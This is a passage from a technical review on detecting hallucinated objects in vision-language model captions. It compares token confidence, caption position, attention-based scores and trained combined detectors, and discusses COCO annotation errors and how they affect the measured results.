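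Changing the order of description is a better test. In one variation, Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the most obvious objects before smaller background details. If order matters, this should make position a better predictor, and for the newer models it did. Position's AUROC rose from 73.9% to 77.1% on Qwen3-VL-8B, from 72.2% to 75.1% on Gemma-4-E4B, and from 77.0% to 78.7% on InternVL2-8B. It hardly changed on the LLaVA-1.5 models, perhaps because they already describe things in that order, and it fell by about a point on InstructBLIP.

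They then reversed the order by prompting "Describe the least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements of the image first" and asking for the most prominent objects afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly scored objects that appeared in both the original and new captions.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, hallucinations now came much earlier, and position detected them no better than NLL or entropy did. SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, below the scores based on internal representations. Position, SVAR and PAS also lost much of their advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. The drop was smaller on the three newer models.

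Hallucinations moved with the hard objects, at least in the older models. If accumulated errors or long text alone made hallucinations come late, they should have stayed near the end whatever the model described first. The instruction might also have encouraged the model to invent small things, but that can't account for the whole result, because the main comparison used objects that the model also mentions without the instruction. The order of description is therefore the best-supported explanation of where hallucinations appear. Accumulated errors and text length may still affect how many there are, as the experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests for early errors.

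### What a positional cue is worth

An object's position can be read from the caption alone, so it can be used even with commercial models that return no probabilities. When checking ordinary detailed captions by hand, it is sensible to start with the last objects mentioned. With LLaVA-1.5, this will find more mistakes than starting with the objects the model was least confident about.

But position contains no evidence about the photograph. If a model wrote the same caption for two pictures, one with a bench and one without, the bench would get the same score both times. Position also depends on the model describing obvious things first to be a useful cue. If a blind user asks what small hazards are on the floor, the hallucinations may come at the beginning of the answer, where a position-based detector would treat them as real objects. Position also can't help with one-word answers.

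Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with the position baseline. Against that baseline, confidence looks poor on COCO by AUROC but roughly competitive on several newer models by AUPRC. Unlike position, confidence is connected to the image, and the two signals overlap only partly. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rank correlation between position and either NLL or entropy was at most 0.43, compared with at least 0.70 for SVAR, PAS, GLSim and contextual lens. *HaloProbe* makes use of this partial overlap by including position as one of several inputs. Even without a trained detector, it makes sense to be more suspicious of an object named with high confidence at the end of a long caption than of one named with equal confidence in the first sentence.

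## Which hallucinated objects do these scores miss, and which real objects do they flag?

NLL and entropy tend to miss hallucinated objects that the preceding text makes easy to predict, such as a knife after a fork. They tend to flag real objects when several other words would also have fit. Both errors occur because a token's probability measures how likely the word is to come next, which can differ from how likely the object is to be in the photograph.

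### Why real objects look doubtful

Suppose a photograph shows a plate, a cup, a fork, a bowl and a bottle, and the caption has reached "On the table there is a". A model that recognizes all five objects might still give each a probability of 0.20, because any of them would be a good continuation. Whichever word it writes, the NLL and the entropy are both 1.61. By NLL, all five real objects look more doubtful than the invented bench, which has a probability of 0.35 and an NLL of 1.05.

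Better eyesight wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about which object to mention first. If the model lists all five without repeating any or adding others, it has fewer choices at each step:

| Place in the list | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All five objects are on the table, but judged by NLL, the first looks most likely to be hallucinated and the last looks completely safe. This is the opposite of the pattern in ordinary captions, where objects mentioned later are hallucinated more often.

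Synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" also cause false alarms. A detector could avoid these by adding up the probabilities of all words for the same object, perhaps with CHAIR's synonym list. This wouldn't help with the objects on the table, because a plate and a cup are different objects. Adding up the probabilities of everything on the table would work, but it would require a list of what is there to begin with.

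Correct but rare words can also be flagged. A model that strongly prefers "footstool" will still occasionally write "ottoman" when sampling, and that word then has high NLL even though the entropy is low. Greedy decoding would have chosen "footstool", so these false alarms mostly affect NLL on sampled captions or captions from another source.

### How many hallucinated objects look safe?

These scores also miss objects that the model hallucinates confidently. If a model gives "knife" a probability of 0.95 and there is no knife in the photograph, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is only 0.05, and the entropy is low too. A real object can have exactly the same probabilities, so no formula that uses only the probabilities at that position can distinguish the two.

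Studies of captions mostly report AUROCs and averages, not how many hallucinated objects had a probability above, say, 0.90. Chen and colleagues' AUROCs for NLL do allow a rough estimate of how many hallucinated objects have a lower NLL than the median real object. If the scores of real and hallucinated objects follow bell curves of equal width, the share is about 11% for InstructBLIP-7B, 20% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 27% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last figure is the least reliable because so many of the hallucination labels for that model are wrong.

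*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a token-probability uncertainty score on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images. At a single threshold, the score had a recall of 64% and a precision of 60%. For every 100 hallucinated objects, it caught 64, missed 36 and flagged about 43 real objects.

That precision may be too high. At the same recall, the AUROC and hallucination rate that Chen and colleagues found for this model imply a precision of about 40%, or roughly 94 real objects flagged for every 64 hallucinated ones. Wang and colleagues may have had a different mix of real and hallucinated objects. At either precision, the score flagged many real objects and still missed more than a third of the hallucinated ones.

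### Where confident errors come from

A model could become confident in an absent object if the text makes it likely and the image is only weak evidence against it. As a simplification, suppose the text sets the odds of an object and the image multiplies them. After "a fork and a", the odds of "knife" might be 20 to 1. If the image cuts them by a factor of four, they are still 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. A real object could get a lower probability if the text makes it unlikely. For an elephant in a living room, the text might set the odds at 1,000 to 1 against, and a clear view of the animal might multiply them by 2,000. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favor, a probability of 0.67.

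The absent knife would therefore have a lower NLL (0.18) than the elephant (0.41). Models don't literally carry out this calculation, but it shows how a detector could flag an unusual object that is plainly visible and miss an ordinary one that the model invented.

Rohrbach and colleagues looked for this influence of text in 2018 by comparing captioning errors with the predictions of two other models. One was an image classifier, which estimated the probability of each object from the photograph alone. The other was a language model trained on COCO captions, which predicted each word from the previous words alone. An error has high image consistency if the classifier gave the object a high probability. Its language consistency is

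$$\frac{1}{R(w_t)}$$

where $R(w_t)$ is the rank of the word $w_t$ among the language model's predictions. They averaged these values over the objects in a caption.

In one example, the caption reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contains no fork. The language model's top three predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", so "fork" has a language consistency of 1. The classifier's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. This error would be expected from a model that predicted the last word from the preceding words without using the image.

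Rohrbach and colleagues then removed components from a captioning model called TopDown. Removing spatial image features, which record what is where in the photograph, raised its CHAIRi from 7.5% to 17.8%. The more a version hallucinated, the closer its errors were to the language model's predictions and the further they were from the classifier's. In a simpler model, FC, errors resembled the language model's early in training and the classifier's later, so it seems to have learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the photograph.

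They also tested models on pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC. The test images were different too, so the new pairs may not explain the whole increase. Still, we would expect an increase if the models had memorized which objects go together.

In captions, "sitting" and "top" often came before an invented dining table, "kitchen" before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed. Models also tended to invent a laptop when the photograph showed a cat, and a chair when it showed a dog. These associations can therefore start from a correctly recognized object, even when the caption has no earlier error.

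Rohrbach and colleagues compared the errors with other models' predictions but did not report the captioning models' own probabilities, so their results don't directly measure confidence. Even the language model's first choice of word can have a probability of only 0.10.

Zhou and colleagues measured these associations with a co-occurrence score. Let $S(a)$ be the set of descriptions that mention object $a$. The score of a caption adds up, for each hallucinated object $h$, how often it occurs with every other object $o$ in the caption:

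$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{h}\sum_{o \neq h} \frac{|S(h) \cap S(o)|}{|S(h)| + |S(o)|}$$

Suppose 100 descriptions mention a fork, 80 mention a knife and 60 mention both. The pair contributes 60/(100 + 80), or 0.33, out of a maximum of 0.50 for two objects that always appear together. If 50 descriptions mention a bench and one of those also mentions a knife, that pair contributes 1/(50 + 80), or less than 0.01.

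Zhou and colleagues report that captions with hallucinated objects tended to have higher scores than captions without them. But the formula adds up values for hallucinated objects only, so a caption without any gets 0. Either the formula guaranteed this result, or they used a different sum for those captions. The score also grows with the number of objects mentioned, which favors long captions, and those have more chances to contain a hallucination. A fairer test would compare real and hallucinated objects in the same caption by their average co-occurrence with the other objects.

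They also prove a theorem about two objects that often appear together in training. In their setup, the model adds the evidence for both objects and names the second if the total is above zero. If the evidence for a fork is +3 and the evidence for a knife is −1, the total is +2 and the model names a knife. The theorem states that training on fewer examples with both objects reduces errors on the second one. This clearly explains how evidence for one object could cause a false report of another, but the setup assumes that the evidence carries over, so the theorem can't show that this happens in a vision-language model.

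Wang and colleagues tried to separate errors of this kind from visual mistakes. For each hallucinated object, they covered the parts of the image that received the most attention when LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the object's name, then had the model describe the image again. If the object disappeared from the caption, they attributed the error to visual uncertainty, as with a round, ceramic-looking patch that the model had called a bowl. If the object was still there, they attributed the error to expectations from context, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none. They attributed about twice as many errors to visual uncertainty as to context.

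That would make about a third of the hallucinations contextual, but the division is rough. A new caption can describe the scene differently and leave out the bowl for reasons unrelated to the covered patch. An object that the new caption still mentions might depend on another visible part of the image.

Confident errors may also come from how the model distributes its attention. *KVSmooth* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, found that when a token spread its attention more evenly over the earlier tokens, hallucinated objects tended to rise in the model's ranking of possible next words, while real objects tended to fall. The paper's explanation is that tokens with very even attention summarize everything so far, and language models tend to introduce something new after such summaries. The correlation was weak, so this can explain only a small part of the confident errors.

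### Which hallucinations survive a blank image?

Chen and colleagues used a simpler test to find hallucinations that don't depend on the photograph. They gave the model its finished caption with a blank gray image and checked what it predicted at the position of each hallucinated object. They classed the hallucination as language-driven if the model still predicted the same object, and as image-sensitive otherwise. They chose gray because it is closer to the average color of a photograph than black or white.

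For LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal-signal scores had a higher AUPRC than NLL and entropy on language-driven hallucinations, by 0.12 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. On image-sensitive hallucinations, NLL and entropy matched the best internal-signal score and beat some of the others by up to 0.11.

Other models showed a similar pattern. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, NLL and entropy even beat every internal-signal score on image-sensitive hallucinations. So the overall advantage of internal-signal scores comes mainly from hallucinations that the text alone can produce, which confidence scores detect poorly.

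A blank image is very different from a model's usual input, so it could disrupt a prediction that had little to do with the photograph. Chen and colleagues point out that this would only misclassify some language-driven cases as image-sensitive. An object that the model still predicts without any picture is unlikely to have depended on the picture.

But the split may also sort hallucinations by confidence. If the model, given the photograph, assigns "bench" a probability of 0.35 and "chair" 0.25, a small change in the image could put "chair" first, because "bench" is only 1.4 times as likely. If it assigns "knife" 0.95 and "spoon" 0.03, the change would have to shift the odds by a factor of more than 30. Confident predictions are therefore more likely to survive any change to the input and end up in the language-driven group. NLL would then do poorly on that group partly because of how the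 group was chosen. Comparing language-driven and image-sensitive hallucinations that started with similar probabilities would show how much of the difference remains.

However, the model doesn't always assign a high probability to language-driven hallucinations. A hallucinated "bench" with a probability of 0.35 is language-driven if "bench" is still the most likely word when the image is blank. NLL can flag such cases.

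### Do the scores respond to the image?

Chen and colleagues tested whether NLL and entropy only measure how well a word fits the text. They recomputed every detection score with a blank image, keeping the original captions and labels. With the blank image, a detector that relies on the photograph should do no better than guessing, while one that ignores it should do as well as before.

NLL and entropy fell to about the level of guessing or below it, and this held across models. They do depend on the image. A made-up example shows how this is compatible with missing language-driven hallucinations:

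| Object | Probability with the photograph | NLL | Probability with a blank image | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe (real) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Knife (hallucinated) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

With the photograph, the hallucinated knife is correctly rated slightly more suspicious than the real giraffe. Without it, the giraffe loses nearly all of its probability because the text does little to predict one, while the knife loses almost none. The giraffe now looks more suspicious than the knife, and if enough pairs behave this way, the detector does worse than guessing.

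The image therefore affects NLL mostly by making real objects more probable. It doesn't necessarily make absent objects improbable, and a detector needs both effects. In the example, the knife still has a probability of 0.80 when the model is given the photograph.

The attention-based scores, SVAR and PAS, gave nearly the opposite result. On LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, they kept most of their performance when the image was blank, probably because the objects were still in the same places in the caption. Their advantage on language-driven hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that they depend on what the image shows. The position baseline, which doesn't use the image, could also beat NLL and entropy on those hallucinations.

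The effect of removing the image varied between models. Without it, SVAR performed worse on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and PAS performed worse on InternVL2-8B. GLSim and contextual lens usually fell to slightly above chance, and internal confidence fell about as far as NLL. So an internal-signal score can depend on the image too, but this has to be tested for each combination of score and model.

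### Does instruction or preference training make it worse?

Vision-language models usually get further training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In text-only language models, this training can make probabilities less trustworthy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models are generally well calibrated after their initial training, meaning that predictions with a probability of 0.70 are right about 70% of the time. Instruction and preference training then make calibration considerably worse. One suggested reason is that a model trained towards preferred answers comes to ignore other answers that may also be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration worsens even when the training makes answers more accurate.

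*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains how a common method, direct preference optimization, could have this effect. The method uses pairs of responses in which one, $y_w$, is preferred to the other, $y_l$. Let $r(y)$ be the probability of a response under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Training raises

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, reaching 0.90 requires $r(y_w)$ to be about 3.5 billion times $r(y_l)$. For responses of 100 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.25 per token. The formula rewards the gap between the two responses and never checks whether a token's probability matches how often it is right.

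How this affects hallucination detection is less clear. If training raised every object's probability without changing their ranking, NLL would keep the same AUROC, but a fixed threshold would miss more hallucinations. The ranking would get worse if the probabilities of hallucinated objects rose more than those of real ones, and poor calibration on text questions doesn't show whether that happens in captions.

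The closest evidence from vision-language models is about confidence expressed in words, which can differ from token probability, and it comes from question answering, not captioning. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident on questions about images and videos, though OpenAI's o3 was consistently well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than models trained for visual reasoning. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which models expressed high certainty in wrong answers about degraded images.

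An early captioning study by Rohrbach and colleagues compared ordinary training with reinforcement learning that rewarded captions for resembling human ones. The reward increased the share of TopDown's captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. The share also rose in two other models, stayed the same in a fourth and fell slightly in a fifth. Training for a reward can therefore increase hallucination, but these rates don't measure confidence.

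Measuring the effect of preference training on the NLL of real and hallucinated objects would require captions from the same vision-language model before and after that training. Comparing different models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, can't isolate this effect because they also differ in image processing, training data and caption length.

### How many apparent errors are annotation gaps?

Some confidently named objects are labeled as hallucinated even though they are in the photograph. Apart from CHAIR's word-matching errors, COCO's annotations have gaps. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate COCO's 5,000 validation images from 2017. The number of objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of this increase comes from different annotation rules, since COCO sometimes annotates a crowd or a pile as a group. In a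 separate check of 600 images, experts found that the original annotations missed 13.1% of visible objects.

These figures overstate the problem for CHAIR, which needs only one annotated example of each class. Many of the missing objects were also small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators clearly agreed on, the number missing fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

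Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked for whole classes that were missing. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about 500 COCO images, and half of its questions concern objects that are absent according to the annotations. Two people re-examined these labels together:

| How POPE chose the absent object | Actually present | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Common in the dataset | 2.6% | 4.4% |
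| Often seen with objects in the image | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| **All** | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Few of the labels were wrong overall, but wrong or ambiguous labels were far more common for objects that often appear with others in the image than for randomly chosen objects. These are also the objects a model is most likely to predict from context. If annotators missed a chair half hidden behind a tennis player, a caption that correctly mentions the chair can look like a hallucination caused by co-occurrence.

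Even a low rate of label errors can produce a large share of the apparent hallucinations, because a model is much more likely to answer "yes" about an object that is in the image than about one that isn't. *DASH* (2025) reports that the model PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. On inspection, the object was in the image in 35 of these cases (25.5%), and another 31 were ambiguous (22.6%). Only 71 were clear mistakes by the model.

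The same should happen with confidently hallucinated objects in captions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model names 1,000 objects with a probability above 0.90 and 30 of them are absent. If CHAIR wrongly labels 2% of the other 970 as hallucinated, 19 of the 49 apparent confident hallucinations (39%) would be real objects. It is therefore important to look at the photographs before counting such cases.

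False alarms can also come from label errors. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of the objects labeled as present in POPE were not visible, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image, a scooter was labeled as a motorcycle. CHAIR uses the same COCO annotations, so if a model writes "motorcycle" with low confidence for that image, CHAIR counts the object as real. A detector that flags the word is then scored as raising a false alarm, even though the low confidence was justified.

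## Does combining confidence with other signals work better?

Combining confidence with other signals works much better than confidence alone. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO photographs, combined detectors reach AUROCs above 90%, compared with roughly 64% to 73% for NLL or entropy. Most of the improvement comes from attention and facts about the caption, such as how often it mentions an object. Confidence adds less, and almost nothing in some recent models.

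There is a simple reason to expect some gain. A fixed NLL threshold is too lenient near the end of a caption, where hallucinations are most common. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier in these studies, can correct for this. It gives each signal a weight and adds them up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{hallucinated})}{P(\text{real})} = w_0 + w_1 \cdot \text{position} + w_2 \cdot \text{NLL}$$

Training picks the weights that best fit a set of labeled objects. Suppose it gives a constant of −4, a weight of 3 for position, which runs from 0 to 1, and a weight of 1 for NLL. The detector flags any object whose total is above zero. At the start of the caption, it flags only objects with an NLL above 4, or a probability below 0.02. The probability cutoff rises to 0.08 in the middle and 0.37 at the end. The detector would flag the hallucinated bench, with its probability of 0.35, as the last word of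 the caption but not in the middle.

### A classifier with 42 inputs

*MetaToken* applies this idea to 42 numbers per object. The table lists them with their average rank in a usefulness test, where 1 is best.

| Input | What it measures | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mentions | How often the caption names the object | 1.4 |
| Image attention (32 inputs) | Average attention from the object's first token to the image, for each of 32 attention heads | 2.1 |
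| Cumulative log probability | Sum of the log probabilities of all tokens from the start of the caption to the object | 3.6 |
| Log probability | Minus the summed NLL of the object's tokens | 5.1 |
| Variation ratio | 1 minus the maximum softmax probability | 6.9 |
| Variance | Spread of the log probabilities over the vocabulary | 6.9 |
| Entropy | Entropy at the object's first token, scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 7.3 |
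| Probability difference | Log probability of the most likely token minus that of the written one | 7.6 |
| Sequence score | Cumulative log probability divided by the number of tokens so far | 8.0 |
| Margin | 1 minus the gap between the two most likely tokens | 8.4 |
| Relative position | Position in the caption divided by its length | 8.8 |

The ranks come from LASSO, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. A heavy enough penalty sets every weight to zero. As the penalty decreases, inputs get nonzero weights one at a time, roughly in order of usefulness. Four inputs were usually enough for a high AUPRC.

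Relative position comes last even though it works well as a detector on its own, probably because it overlaps with two other inputs in the regression. Cumulative log probability roughly tracks position, since every token adds a negative number and the total falls steadily through the caption. Attention to the image also tends to fall as the caption grows.

To train the classifiers, *MetaToken* had four models describe 5,000 COCO images, using nucleus sampling and the prompt "Describe all objects in the image." CHAIR supplied the labels. The classifiers learned from 80% of the captions and faced the other 20% as a test, with results averaged over ten random splits. One classifier was logistic regression and the other was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Boosting did slightly better in most cases, and these are its results in percent:

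| Model | Hallucination rate | NLL AUROC | Entropy AUROC | All inputs AUROC | NLL AUPRC | All inputs AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 10.4 | 73.2 | 66.2 | 89.9 | 25.6 | 56.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 30.2 | 71.9 | 68.3 | 88.9 | 50.7 | 77.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 67.0 | 63.2 | 89.7 | 25.4 | 57.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.7 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 36.6 | 72.6 |

With the full set of inputs, the classifier beats NLL by 17 to 23 AUROC points and roughly doubles its AUPRC on three of the four models. The improvement is much less visible in accuracy. On InstructBLIP, the classifier labels 91.5% of objects correctly, but labeling every object as real would be correct for almost 90%.

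NLL also beats entropy on all four models, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found with greedy decoding. Sampling probably explains this, since drawing an unlikely word raises the NLL but not the entropy. A longer version of *MetaToken* repeats the test with beam search on two of the models, where entropy slightly beats NLL.

Another advantage of the classifier's output over a raw NLL is that it is a calibrated probability. On average, its predicted chance of hallucination differed from the actual frequency by about 1 to 2 percentage points. The classifier is also fast, taking 0.07 seconds per image to compute the inputs and half a second to train the logistic regression.

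The longer version also tests adding a score from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a phrase such as "a photo of a bench" matches the image. The score raised the AUPRC from 72.6% to 75.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 77.0% to 80.8% on mPLUG-Owl, so the 42 inputs had missed some information in the image.

### Why repetition and position can mislead

The most useful input in *MetaToken* is the number of times the caption mentions the object. *HaloProbe* also found this pattern in 5,000 COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the model usually names a hallucinated object once but often repeats real ones. This may be partly because hallucinated objects tend to appear late in the caption, which leaves little room to repeat them.

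Both studies score later mentions of an object as well as the first, so their results are hard to compare with those of Chen and colleagues, who score only the first. A caption about a dog, for example, may name it four times, which gives the detector four mentions of a real object that are easy to recognize because they repeat.

Position and repetition can also distort the other signals. Researchers had often reported that real objects receive more attention to the image than hallucinated ones. *HaloProbe* compared objects at the same position and found that, at most positions, hallucinated objects received as much attention or more. A made-up example shows how both findings can be true:

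| Objects | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 30% | 0.18 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones both early and late in the caption, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is low for all objects. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled.

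Repetition explains most of the remaining difference in attention. The model attends more to the image at first mentions of an object than at later ones, and hallucinated mentions are more often first mentions than correct ones are. When *HaloProbe* compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in average attention largely disappeared. Chen and colleagues similarly found that SVAR, which sums attention to the image, mostly tracks position in LLaVA-1.5's captions.

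### Keeping caption facts apart from decoding signals

A classifier given all the signals at once may rely on position and repetition, because they are simple to learn and work well on ordinary captions. It may then learn little from the other signals. *HaloProbe* therefore trains two networks.

One network estimates $g$, the probability that an object is real given only $c$, its position in the caption and number of mentions. The network trains on ordinary captions, where most objects are real.

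The other network estimates $f$ from the caption facts and the decoding signals $s$ (attention and confidence). Its training data is balanced so that, for any combination of caption facts, half of the examples are real and half are hallucinated. For instance, if hallucinated objects are rare among early first mentions, the training set repeats them until they make up half of that group. Knowing that an object comes early then doesn't help predict whether it is real, so the network has to use the decoding signals.

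With equal numbers in both classes, Bayes' rule gives $f$ a simple meaning:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{real}, c)}{p(s \mid \text{hallucinated}, c)}$$

The left side is the odds implied by $f$. The right side measures how much more likely these decoding signals are for a real object than for a hallucinated one in the same place. To get the odds for an ordinary caption, multiply by the odds from the caption facts, $g/(1-g)$. Converting back to a probability gives

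$$P(\text{real} \mid s, c) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the decoding signals count slightly against an object, with $f = 0.4$. Early in the caption, where $g$ might be 0.9, the probability that the object is real is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 0.86. Later, where $g$ might be 0.6, it is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.24), or 0.50. For the probability to be that low at the early position, $f$ would have to drop to 0.1.

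The network for $f$ has 4,102 inputs, and 4,096 of them describe attention. They measure how strongly each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads attends to its 20 most attended image patches and how evenly it spreads that attention, both when the model writes the object's token and one step later. Only three inputs measure confidence: the entropy, the highest logit and the maximum softmax probability, all computed from the top 100 tokens. The last three are position, number of mentions and a marker for the first mention.

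### How much does confidence contribute?

*HaloProbe* reports an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and AUROCs of 93.6% on MiniGPT-4 and 91.8% on Shikra. Its precision of 92.5% and recall of 95.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B treat real objects as the positive class, so they don't directly measure how well it detects hallucinated ones. Together with the accuracy, they imply that the detector caught only about 60% of the hallucinated objects and that a little over 70% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated, which is still a good result for this model.

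To measure what each signal contributes, *HaloProbe* replaces it with random noise:

| Signals available | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| All except confidence | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| All except number of mentions | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| All except the first-mention marker | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| All except position | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| All except attention | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Attention and confidence only | 92.1% | 88.1% |
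| Caption facts only | 81.7% | 83.9% |

Removing confidence lowers AUROC by only 0.6 points, less than removing any other signal. The differences among the first few rows are small and have no error bars, so their exact order may not mean much. Attention is clearly the most important signal, but its overall average is misleading because the information is in how individual heads behave.

Without attention, confidence still adds only 1.1 points to the caption facts (82.8% against 81.7%). This comparison may understate the value of confidence, because the network still received thousands of attention inputs, now filled with noise, and may have learned false patterns from them. Both accuracies are slightly below the 84.6% the network scores by labeling objects as real when every input is noise. A small classifier with only confidence and the caption facts might do better.

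Chen and colleagues found a larger contribution. They trained logistic regressions on 5,000 COCO training images and tested them on the 5,000 validation images from their main experiment, starting with position alone and adding groups of scores. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

| Signals | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| Adding SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| Adding contextual lens and GLSim | 61% |
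| Adding internal confidence | 66% |
| Adding NLL and entropy | 71% |

NLL and entropy were added last, so their five-point gain comes on top of what every other signal had already contributed. That makes it more impressive than the equal gain from internal confidence, which might have been smaller if the order had been reversed. The gain also fits the earlier finding that NLL and entropy do comparatively well on image-sensitive hallucinations, where the internal-signal scores lose their advantage.

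SVAR and PAS are two of the best detectors on their own, but they add almost nothing to the combination because position already covers most of what they measure. Position divided by caption length scores 56% alone, better than plain position, SVAR and PAS combined. The full combination still scores far higher than any single signal.

Confidence matters more here than in *HaloProbe* partly because the measures differ, and AUPRC can change a lot when AUROC barely does. *HaloProbe* also uses much richer attention inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a model's output entropy tends to be higher when its attention heads attend to different places, so a network that receives each head's attention separately may already have much of the information in entropy. Chen and colleagues reduce attention to two totals, which can't capture these differences between heads.

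The gain from NLL and entropy also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues found the clearest improvement on the two LLaVA-1.5 models and smaller improvements on the other four. On Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, SVAR and PAS added more to position, and NLL and entropy added less. On Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, no other signal added much once contextual lens and GLSim were included. The case for including confidence is therefore strongest for models from 2023. CHAIR's errors may hide some of the value of confidence on newer models, but there is no direct evidence of that.

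### Does the result hold for whole statements?

Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, also trained simple classifiers on token probabilities, but for a different task. They selected 350 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 that each contained at least one hallucination. Annotators wrote four short statements based on each description, such as "There is a handbag", and labeled them true or false. Some of the 1,400 statements concern colors or relations between objects, and 42.9% are false.

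The classifiers received statistics about the passage behind each statement, such as the average and spread of its token probabilities. For the handbag, the passage is "There is also a handbag visible in the scene", in which "handbag" is one word of nine. The other eight mostly reflect phrasing, so they dilute the evidence about the object. These results therefore can't show how well the probability of an object word works in a caption:

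| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 59–61% |
| LLaVA's answer when asked whether the statement is correct | 63% |
| Both | 65–66% |
| PaliGemma's answer to the same question | 76% |
| PaliGemma's answer and token probabilities | 74–76% |

The ranges cover three types of classifier. Adding token probabilities to LLaVA's check of its own statements improved results by about two points, but adding them to the answers of PaliGemma, a separate vision-language model, did not improve results. Confidence seems to help most when the other evidence is weak.

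Azachi and colleagues also ran each description through the model without the image or the prompt. The probabilities with and without the image had an average rank correlation of 0.74, which means much of a token's probability comes from the text alone. Giving the classifiers both sets of probabilities raised the AUROC by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

### What the extra accuracy costs

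NLL works on any model's captions without training, while a combined detector needs thousands of labeled captions. *MetaToken* used 4,000 captions per model, which contain about 29,000 labeled mentions for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On COCO, CHAIR labels the mentions automatically. For other kinds of photograph, someone has to annotate the images and decide which words count as which object. For BDD100K, a collection of street scenes that was already annotated, *MetaToken* wrote a synonym list for ten classes. The list puts "vehicle" under "car", so a caption that calls a lone truck a vehicle would count as hallucinating a car.

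On the street scenes, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 87% to 92%, compared with 61% to 64% for NLL. But they had trained on other captions of street scenes by the same model. This shows that the method works on a second dataset, but not that a detector trained on one kind of photograph works on another. A new vision-language model also requires retraining, because a particular attention head in one model has no counterpart in another.

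A trained detector can also learn the mistakes in its labels. For example, captions often close with a remark about who might enjoy the place, and CHAIR counts those people as hallucinated. A classifier could learn to flag objects in closing remarks, and this would raise its test score because CHAIR labels the test captions too. The risk is bigger for recent models, where far more of CHAIR's hallucination labels are wrong.

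Another risk is that a detector learns how a model usually describes COCO photographs. *HaloProbe* tested this by picking hallucinated objects from tokens 10 to 30 and real ones from tokens 110 to 130, the reverse of the usual order. A classifier with ordinary training got 52.7% of them right on average, close to guessing. The version that separates caption facts from decoding signals got 62.3%, still poor for a detector with an AUROC of 93.5% on ordinary captions.

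Balanced training also helps less than its design suggests. When *HaloProbe* tested the network for $f$ on objects balanced by position, AUROC was 87.7% with balanced training and 87.6% without, so the ranking of objects was essentially the same. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with balanced training because the cutoff between real and hallucinated objects was better.

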